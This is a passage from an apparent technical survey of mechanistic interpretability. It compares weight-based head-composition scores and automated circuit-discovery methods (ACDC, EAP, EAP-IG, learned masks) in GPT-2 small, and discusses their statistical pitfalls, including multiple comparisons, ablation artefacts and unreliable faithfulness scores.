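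### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave all 64 directions equal weight. Their measure depends only on how much two subspaces overlap, not on singular values. For Q-composition, one subspace contains the directions the earlier head writes to, and the other contains the directions from which the later head builds its queries.

The overlap is defined by principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is the sum of their squared cosines:

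$$PK = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and the columns of $U'$ do the same for the other. For example, two planes through the origin in ordinary space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0°. If they meet at 60°, the second angle is 60° and the kernel is $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. For two heads in GPT-2 small, the kernel ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces.

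Unlike the composition score for Q-composition, the kernel doesn't depend on the later head's keys or the earlier head's values, because it compares the output weights directly with the query weights. Rewriting the weights also barely changes the kernel. Before the rewriting, 42 of its 60 highest-scoring connections in GPT-2 small involved at least one head with a known role, and 41 did afterwards.

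In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel clearly picked out the connections from two previous-token heads to the keys of the strongest induction head. The composition score highlighted only one of these connections and was also relatively high for many other pairs of heads.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small contain heads with known roles in IOI. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads, mostly following Wang and colleagues, and ranked all 9,504 pairs by score. Going down the list, they tracked precision, the share of heads found so far that had a label, and recall, the share of labelled heads found so far. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one, since a quarter of the heads have labels.

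| | Queries | Keys | Values | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |

The composition score is barely better than chance on average. The kernel does better, but the test only checks whether the heads in a pair have labels, not whether they communicate, so a connection between two unrelated labelled heads counts as a success. Position in the network also helps. Of the 36 heads in the last three layers, 13 have labels, so a ranking that put these heads first would start with a precision of 36%.

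The individual connections are more informative. The kernel's 20 highest-scoring connections into queries include one from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. Its top 20 into keys include connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, a type for which Merullo and colleagues' method found no dominant component. However, previous-token head 4.11 also scores highly with many other heads, so its overlap is not specific to induction.

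The 20 strongest connections into values don't include the step between these connections in the IOI chain, which runs from a duplicate-token or induction head to an S-inhibition head. Merullo and colleagues had found a connection of this kind through just two components. A sum over 64 angles can easily miss such a narrow channel. A search for single components has the opposite weakness and can miss broad channels.

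Across all pairs, the two scores agree well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop comes from selecting pairs for being extreme on at least one score. Still, a diagram of only the strongest connections would look very different depending on which score was used.

The kernel also had the highest mean PR-AUC in two other small language models, scoring 0.268 in BLOOM-560M, compared with 0.141 for the composition score, and 0.251 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, compared with 0.190. In Qwen2, as in many recent models, groups of heads share the same keys and values. Scores computed from the weights alone are therefore identical for connections from an earlier head to the keys of every head in a group, and likewise for connections to their values.

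### How much overlap is more than chance?

The kernel's chance level follows from the size of the subspaces. Each of the 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span one random subspace has, on average, one twelfth of its squared length inside the other, so the expected total is

$$\frac{64^2}{768} = 5.33$$

Yamagiwa and colleagues also derived the variance for random subspaces. The standard deviation is

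$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\cdot 64\cdot(768-64)}{768\sqrt{767\cdot 770}} \approx 0.108$$

By this standard, a kernel of 5.7 would be more than 3 standard deviations above chance, but trained heads often overlap far more than that. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type, such as the query weights of two heads, and found an average kernel of 7.65, which is 21 standard deviations above the random mean. Query weights can't send information to other query weights, so such an overlap can't reflect a connection.

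The random baseline treats all directions in the residual stream as equally likely, but trained heads use some directions more than others. If information about names lies in certain directions, many heads will learn to read from or write to them. A head that writes name information then overlaps with a later head that reads name information, even if the later head gets all its information from the embeddings. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore caution against using the random distribution as a test of significance and recommend a baseline built from the model's own weights.

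The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose two heads share exactly two directions and their other 62 are random. The expected kernel is

$$2 + \frac{62^2}{766} \approx 7.02$$

This is more than 15 standard deviations above the random mean but below the average of 7.65 for weights of the same type. A real two-dimensional channel could therefore look highly significant compared with random subspaces without standing out among trained ones.

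A score based only on the best-aligned directions also needs a baseline. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses such a score, the cosine of the first principal angle, for a two-layer model with one head per layer. The score rose sharply during training as the model began to generalise to new kinds of sequence. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, however, the best-aligned directions of two random subspaces would have a cosine of about 0.55.

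Information can only flow from earlier layers to later ones, which provides a useful control when analyzing the weights. One can compare what earlier heads write with what later heads read, and then what later heads write with what earlier heads read. Only the forward comparison can reflect communication. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the forward overlaps differed strongly from the random distribution, while the backward ones were much closer to it. This is good evidence that training shapes the connections between heads in general, but it doesn't identify which pairs communicate, since later heads could be reading information that many components write in the same directions.

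### From a possible connection to one the model uses

Merullo and colleagues searched for further components with high composition scores for the queries and keys of name mover 9.9, and component 0 of head 8.3 stood out. Artificially scaling this component's output changed 9.9's attention, so the connection exists. But deleting the component changed the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01, so the model hardly relies on the connection for this task.

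The component may matter elsewhere. In a small set of test sentences, head 8.3 attended from a verb to a suitable object, such as from "eating" to "pork", much more than from "drinking" to "pork". Merullo and colleagues suggest that it helps head 9.9 find relevant words to copy. On ordinary web text, adding a large multiple of the component's output moved 9.9's attention slightly in the expected direction on average, but the results varied from text to text.

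Weights alone can't show whether two heads compose on a given input, because a head's attention pattern depends on that input. For V-composition, the later head must attend to a position where the earlier head wrote something useful. If the earlier head attends to a token from which it copies almost nothing, even a perfect overlap between the two heads' weights has almost no effect. Scores based on weights also leave out normalisation and any route through an MLP, so the earlier head can still affect the later one when their weights don't overlap.

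A score at chance level doesn't rule out communication either. *Algorithmic capabilities of random transformers* reports that transformers with random internal weights can perform structured algorithmic tasks after training only how they encode their inputs. Such a model's composition scores stay at chance level whatever it learns. Even random subspaces of this size overlap, and a trained embedding can place information in directions that happen to pass between heads. The paper concludes that inspecting weight matrices without also studying the model's behaviour on natural data may be fundamentally limited.

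Measurements taken while a model runs can include information that the weights alone leave out. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the connections into each head of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts. It found S-inhibition heads among the heads feeding into the name movers every time, and previous-token heads among those feeding into the induction heads 98% of the time. The median rank was 4 in both cases.

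Even so, a connection can be active without being specific to the task. When the ranking included heads from layer 0, two duplicate-token heads ranked near the top almost every time. The same happened on comparison prompts with no repeated name, because these heads write at every position. The paper therefore doesn't count their high ranks as further evidence that detecting the repeated name matters for IOI.

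## How do automated searches find multi-layer paths?

Tracing the IOI circuit by hand took many patching experiments, and a researcher had to choose each one. Since 2023, several groups have automated this work. Most of their methods start from a graph of the whole model and return the edges that seem to matter for one task. Any chain of returned edges from the input to the output counts as a path.

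### How large is the graph?

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A head in layer $\ell$ (counting from 0) can read from the embedding and from the 12 heads and one MLP of every earlier layer, which makes $1+13\ell$ sources, and it has three inputs. An MLP has one input and can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer. The output can read from all 157 components before it:

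$$\underbrace{36\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell)}_{\text{into heads: } 31{,}320} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13+13\ell)}_{\text{into MLPs: } 1{,}014} \;+\; \underbrace{157}_{\text{into output}} \;=\; 32{,}491$$

This graph has one node per head, whatever the token position, so the docstring head that does different jobs at two positions would be a single node. Any subset of the edges could be the circuit, which gives $2^{32{,}491}$ candidates, so every method needs a way to avoid testing them all.

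Most methods also need pairs of prompts. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" in the clean prompt to a third name, such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely. The researcher must also choose a metric, such as the logit difference, and a replacement for ablated activations.

### Path patching by hand

Wang and colleagues worked in rounds, starting with the logits as the receiver. In each round, they patched every head's direct connection to the current receivers, and the heads with large effects became the next receivers.

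A round takes at most 144 measurements, one per head, but the researcher decides where to look next. Wang and colleagues followed only the queries of the name movers. This was reasonable, since the name movers' values seemed to be plain copies of names and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to hold much information about the task. But it left composition through keys and values out of the search at that step. Their "direct" routes could also pass through MLPs, so one arrow between two heads in their diagram may correspond to several edges in the automated graph.

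### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) is an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It works backwards like a human researcher, but tests every edge:

1. Start with the full graph and take the components in order from the output to the input.
2. At each component, replace the activation on one incoming edge with its value on the corrupted prompt.
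3. Measure the KL divergence, which is zero when the reduced graph gives the same next-token probabilities as the full model and grows as they move apart. If it rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge.

In a small example, heads A, B and C run in sequence. Head B writes two numbers: $p$, which it copies from head A, and $q$, which it takes from its own token. Head C reads $p$ and passes it to the output. The output also reads $q$ directly from B, and A adds 0.2 to the output directly. On the clean prompt, $p$ and $q$ are both 1, so the score is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2. On the corrupted prompt, all these values are 0. For simplicity, the table uses the fall in this score instead of the KL divergence and leaves out the edges from the embedding.

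| Edge, in the order tested | Fall in score | Decision at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| C → output | 1 | Keep |
| B → output | 1 | Keep |
| A → output | 0.2 | Remove |
| B → C | 1 | Keep |
| A → C | 0 | Remove |
| A → B | 1 | Keep |

ACDC keeps the path from A through B and C to the output, and drops the direct path from A. With a threshold of 0.1, it would keep both. With a threshold of 1.5, it would remove everything, because no single removal causes a loss greater than 1. The threshold limits only the loss from each removal, so the total can be much larger.

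ACDC runs one forward pass per edge, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components. This takes a lot of computation for a large model, but the growth is not exponential, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) claim in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Other results depended heavily on the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when it used logit difference as the metric, and when it used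 KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds. In one case, the order in which it tested a component's incoming edges also changed the result.

### Estimating every edge with gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates what patching would do without patching anything. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and $L$ the loss, such as the negative logit difference. The score of the edge from $u$ to an input of $v$ is

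$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_{v} L$$

The gradient $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the loss changes when that input of $v$ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the full change in that input gives the effect the patch would have if the loss changed at a constant rate. Two forward passes and one backward pass score all 32,491 edges. Syed and colleagues then keep the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores, so the user chooses $k$ instead of a threshold.

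EAP's estimates can be poor. In the four-layer docstring model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. EAP also can't use KL divergence as its metric, because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is at its minimum, so the gradient and every score are zero.

Zero or tiny gradients are a particular problem for attention. In the earlier induction example, a matching score of 10 gave the correct position an attention of 0.9998. Patching the previous-token head reduces the score to 0 and the attention to 0.2, a fall of 0.80. But softmax is almost flat at a score of 10, with a gradient of about 0.00018, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.0018, more than 400 times too small.

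Hanna and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. With $e$ and $e'$ for the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the EAP-IG score is

$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

EAP-IG uses $m = 5$, so it takes roughly five times as much computation as EAP. In the induction example, averaging the gradient at scores of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 gives an estimated fall of 0.61, much closer to 0.80. The example blends the score directly, whereas EAP-IG blends the embeddings and the model computes everything else, so the activations needn't follow a straight line. Because the blended prompts differ from the clean one, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence.

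### Learning a mask

The methods so far judge edges one at a time. A learned mask considers them together. It gives each edge $e$ from component $u$ a number $m_e$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted activations, and trains these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed:

$$\text{edge input} = m_e\, z_u + (1-m_e)\, z'_u, \qquad \min_m \; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{masked model}\big) + \lambda \sum_e m_e$$

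The first term keeps the output the same, and the second penalises every edge that stays in the circuit. After training, researchers round the mask to 0 or 1. They have to choose the penalty $\lambda$, the length of training and the rounding rule. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method of this kind, subnetwork probing, which masks whole components instead of edges.

Learning a mask takes a training run and a lot of memory. In *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) could run an edge-masking method called uniform gradient sampling (UGS) only on their two smallest models. A mask method in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) needs no corrupted prompts and trains for 1,000 epochs by default. Training rewards a mask only for producing the right output, so the full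 model may use a different path to produce it.

### When do important edges make a chain?

The three-head example can be rewired so that nothing from A reaches C, without changing any row of its table. In the rewired version, C reads $q$ instead of $p$, and the output reads $p$ directly from B. Patching A → B still lowers the score by 1, now through B's direct edge to the output. Patching B → C also still lowers it by 1, because C loses $q$. ACDC makes the same six decisions and draws the same path from A through B to C. EAP gives the same scores too, because everything in the example is linear. Faithfulness is also the same, since the returned circuit scores 2 out of 2.2 in both versions.

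Patching the whole path distinguishes the two versions. The experimenter changes A's output only where it enters B, passes the resulting change in B only to C, and passes the change in C only to the output. The score then falls by 1 in the first version and stays the same in the second.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised this to any set of paths. They rewrite the model so that every path has its own copy of the input. With two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, ignoring attention between positions, the four paths are

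$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are the same text, the computation is the same as the ordinary model's. To test a hypothesis, researchers feed the real text to the paths it includes and a different text to all the others. The score is one minus the ratio of the average remaining error to the error when none of the paths in question receives the real text.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the standard three paths into the induction heads explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss for each token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raised this to 55.2% by adding paths much as the causal-scrubbing researchers had done, including paths that let the heads match several recent tokens. They then looked at individual words the reduced model got wrong, and one of the two heads also seemed to copy words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding word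 matched. Giving that head's keys access to the word itself raised the total to 73.5%.

This test needs a hypothesis about paths. Automated searches usually score edges instead, because GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but about 3.4 million three-head paths, even excluding paths through MLPs. The searches rarely test each chain of edges in the resulting diagrams as a whole.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

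Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for a circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference after ablating everything outside a given set.

- A circuit is faithful if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- It is complete if $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of its components, so that the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
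- It is minimal if, for each component $v$, there is some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large, so that $v$ makes a difference at least once.

Suppose a model has two separate chains that can each produce the answer alone. A circuit with only one of the chains is faithful but incomplete. If we remove that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still works. Patching edges one at a time would miss both chains, because the model can still produce the answer through the other chain. ACDC would remove the chain it tested first and keep the other.

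Completeness is the hardest criterion to check, because the 26 heads of the IOI circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, there is a set $K$ for which removing the head changes the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference, though 1% is a low bar.

Studies of automated searches mostly report faithfulness and circuit size. Hanna and colleagues hoped to make their circuits more complete by also keeping edges with large negative effects, but they didn't test completeness because it would have taken too much computation.

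### How do the methods compare?

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG circuits at least as faithful as EAP circuits. Patching each edge exactly still worked much better for IOI, quickly passing 80% faithfulness, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% when the metric was the logit difference.

EAP failed completely on subject–verb agreement. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, so they could receive only corrupted information, and a high score for an edge leaving such a head was of little use. When the researchers pruned these heads, nothing was left of the 100- and 200-edge circuits. EAP also missed the edge from the embedding to the first MLP, which the other methods found and which faithfulness on this task depends on.

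Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four tasks and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They measured each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and took the area between the faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness. Lower is better. They also trained a small model to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model, they report the chance that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it, so higher is better. A selection of their results:

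| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
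| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs does best on average across all their tests. Blending activations instead is often slightly better but takes longer, because the compute it needs also grows with the number of layers. Information flow routes, which did worse than every other method except random scores, don't use patching. Ferrando and colleagues note that the method therefore needs only one forward pass and avoids misleading results from backup heads.

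Exact patching is excellent on GPT-2 small but does worse than random on the known circuit, even though EAP is supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts because the method is slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. This second point can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient methods also score edges separately.

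These area scores depend little on how well a method finds the small circuits that researchers usually draw. The random score of about 0.75 is what we would expect if circuits with up to half of all edges recovered nothing. A method could fail completely on every circuit with up to 1% of the edges (about 325 in GPT-2 small) and still score below 0.02. The differences between the best methods are therefore too small to show which one finds the best small circuits.

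The results also depend on how researchers ablate the other edges. Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which using a different ablation reversed the ranking of methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proposed a newer approach called spectral circuit analysis, whose search doesn't use corrupted prompts. They take 100 examples of a task, write five paraphrases of each, and compute gradients, which measure how the loss would change with each of the model's weights. They average the gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the effect of wording. For each layer's heads and each layer's MLP, a singular value decomposition then finds the few directions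 that account for most of the gradients across examples. A component ranks highly if it has a large share of these directions and the gradients in its layer point in consistent directions.

On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m, the rankings were about as good as those from EAP and EAP-IG, or better. But the method ranks heads and MLPs, not edges, so finding a path still requires patching the connections between the top-ranked heads. It also scores a head only by its value and output weights, so it doesn't show whether the head matters because of its queries, keys or values. The metric can also reintroduce a contrast, since the logit difference for IOI compares the right answer with a specific wrong one.

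### The IOI circuit as a yardstick

Zhang et al. report that their ten highest-ranked heads for IOI all belong to Wang's 26-head circuit. That circuit contains only 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, so this is far better than chance. Conmy et al. and Syed et al. also judged their methods by how well they recover circuits found by hand.

Such agreement is good evidence that a search finds heads with measurable effects, but it doesn't show that the search has found the right connections. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits were not always faithful, even when they shared most of their components with circuits found by hand. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the hand-made circuit and warn that it probably includes some unnecessary edges and misses more important ones. The circuit's failures on the completeness test support the claim that it misses important edges. If a search found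 the missing parts, a comparison with the hand-made circuit would count them as mistakes.

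## How can a search return a path the model does not use?

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The earlier head in each pair could feed the later one's queries, keys or values, which makes 28,512 possible links. These combine into about 3.4 million three-head chains. Suppose that none of the links matters for a task, but each has a 1% chance of passing the search's test anyway. The expected numbers of false links and of chains made of two false links are then

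$$28{,}512 \times 0.01 \approx 285, \qquad 3{,}421{,}440 \times 0.01^2 \approx 342$$

With an error rate of 0.1%, they fall to about 29 and 3.

The figures for chains are only illustrative because they assume that links pass independently. If one head reacts badly to ablation, many of its links may pass together, and there could be many more false chains. Chains can also combine real links with false ones. A real link from layer 4 to layer 7 (counting from 0) belongs to 288 three-head chains, so at a 1% error rate about three of them would join it to a false link.

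Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a well-known neuroscience case. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for how many it tested.

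The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For 28,512 links, a rate of 5% becomes about 0.00018%. A comparison with $B$ random alternatives can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so 20 alternatives are enough to test one claim at the 5% level, but testing every link at the corrected rate would take about 570,000 alternatives per link. Using the search to pick a few chains and then testing only those on new prompts takes far less computation.

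Most searches don't use a significance test. For example, if the user asked EAP for 200 edges, it would return 200 even from a model that can't do the task. Many of the errors are also systematic, so adding more prompts doesn't remove them.

### Activations the model never meets

Replacing an activation with zeros or random noise can push a model into states that never occur on real text. An edge may then seem important because the replacement disturbs later components, even if they don't use the information the edge normally carries. Using an average or an activation from another prompt keeps the model closer to its normal states, but leaves in place whatever the prompts have in common.

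*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, even in a model with a known algorithm. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny compiled transformers, one of which has an edge that carries only token positions. These positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros removes the positions and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, so ACDC seemed to fail when it used corrupted prompts. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly. Whether such an edge is an artefact therefore depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

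Even activations from real prompts can give misleading results when they are combined. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found that replacing the IOI circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. The same happened with the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years. The effect disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros instead. This is probably because a full replacement gives the model's normal answer to the corrupted prompt, while a partial one feeds later components a mixture of activations from two prompts.

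### Gradients, backup heads and cancelling errors

In the earlier induction example, EAP's linear estimate was more than 400 times too small. Such estimates can also be too large. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two positions, and a patch would raise one of the scores by 10. The attention to that position can rise by at most 0.5, but the slope at the starting point is 0.25, so the linear estimate is 2.5. Underestimates can produce false edges too, because a search that keeps a fixed number of edges replaces a real edge it misses with another one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) adds that fast approximations like these add noise to the scores, on top of the variation between prompts.

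Redundancy causes a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer toy model in which either of two heads is enough for the output:

$$\text{output} = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x - y)$$

When both heads write 1, a small change in either has no effect, so a gradient-based ranking of heads missed both. ACDC removed the first head it tested and kept the other. A learned mask also kept only one head. It kept some other inputs too, and Conmy and colleagues could not explain why.

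Backup heads can make a search return the wrong head. For example, a main head might contribute 1 to the score, while its backup contributes 0.95, but only when the main head is off. A search might ablate whole heads in turn and remove any whose ablation lowers the score by less than 0.5. Ablating the main head first lowers the score by only 0.05, so the search removes it. Ablating the backup then lowers the score by 0.95, so the search keeps it, even though the intact model doesn't use it. These numbers are realistic, since disabling all three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Edge searches are less prone to this error, because they can cut the main head's connection to the output while leaving its connection to the backup intact.

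When a search removes many edges at once, their effects can also cancel. Suppose that ablating any one of 20 edges changes the score by 1, with ten raising it and ten lowering it, and that the effects add up. About 18% of the million or so possible sets of these edges can then be ablated without changing the score, including the set of all 20. A search could therefore discard 20 edges that matter, and the remaining circuit would still score as perfectly faithful. A researcher commenting on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suspects that this is common. The commenter argues that with enough nodes to choose from, one can get almost any result by ablating important nodes whose errors cancel. Learned masks seem especially vulnerable because training directly rewards such combinations.

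### Reused prompts and adjustable thresholds

Choosing edges and testing them on the same prompts makes a circuit look better than it is. If 28,512 edges had no effect and their measurements contained only normally distributed noise, the largest estimate would typically be more than four standard errors from zero. On new prompts, the estimate for that same edge would average zero. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit by Seth and colleagues, therefore uses 256 examples for discovery and another 256 for evaluation by default. This removes errors due to chance, but a bad ablation will distort the results in the same way on both sets.

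The threshold gives researchers another way to fool themselves. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the four-layer docstring model with several settings and compared the results with the circuit that researchers had drawn by hand:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
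| ACDC, threshold 0.067, using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ACDC, threshold 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Drawn by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit looks most like the hand-drawn diagram. But the logit difference between the right name and the strongest wrong one is negative for both circuits, so on average they favour a wrong name. Someone who adjusted the threshold until the circuit resembled the diagram would have chosen a circuit that can't do the task.

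Adjusting the threshold until faithfulness reaches 100% isn't safe either, because the score can rise and fall along the way and come close to 100% while the circuit is still missing a lot. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies circuits made of learned features instead of heads. One circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's, and another's was 0.07 times. As the researchers lowered the threshold, faithfulness approached 100% unevenly. Learned masks also have adjustable settings, including the learning rate and the mask's starting values, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

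### Searching a network that has no circuit

A direct way to check a search for artefacts is to run it on a model that has no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues took a two-layer model that does induction and shuffled parts of each layer's query, key and value matrices, and the biases of any MLPs. This destroys what the model has learned but preserves general properties such as the average size of its activations. They then used each search method to look for a subgraph of the shuffled network that imitated the original model.

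All the methods matched the original network's output much more closely when they searched the trained network than when they searched the shuffled one, so they detect something real. But the gradient-based head ranking and the learned mask also improved the match in the shuffled network when they ablated with zeros, and the mask improved it somewhat with corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

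*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for other methods. In its example, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than chance. A correction for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. The classifier's success is less likely to be chance, since even random weights preserve some information about the words, but it isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

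For circuits, the paper's greater concern is redundancy. If two chains can each produce the answer, ablation may support either one, and more data won't settle which is "the" circuit. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy models that found many incompatible circuits, even after the researchers selected for both faithfulness and small size. It recommends reporting all the circuits that fit equally well rather than just one. This is practical in a toy model, but a graph with 32,491 edges has too many candidates to list.

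### How much can the ablation change the score?

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues remeasured this with small changes to the method. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score, while ignoring token positions or using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered it. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100% and others below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

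Scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. This happens when the full model gives the right name only a slightly higher logit than the wrong one, because the score is divided by that small difference. The overall score then depends heavily on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages gives 288%.

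Shi and colleagues replaced the single score with formal tests. The three strictest check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it eliminates all information about the model's performance, and whether every edge is needed. For the last test, they repeatedly add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges to measure how much effect an irrelevant edge tends to have. Each edge in the original circuit must have a larger effect than that, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

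Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit in a small model passed the second and third, and the docstring circuit passed only the third. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and half of the edges from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

The same two circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, although the IOI circuit has only about 3% of them. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a random circuit that lacks 10% of the model's edges will almost certainly lack some of the roughly 1,000 in the IOI circuit. The result still shows that the IOI circuit as a whole is not due to chance. It doesn't show that any particular edge is needed, and a fifth of the circuit's edges seem to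 be unnecessary.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

A better search won't help if the worse of two circuits can get the better faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit on 100 validation prompts by its KL divergence from the full model. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model or, in the greater-than task, how often it gave a correct answer. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better validation score did worse on the second measure.

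The edited circuits were first made by swapping components in known circuits, without a search. In one small model with a known mechanism, zero ablation ranked an edited circuit above the true one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuit matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the true one did.

They then ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, with activations from other prompts as replacements:

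| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
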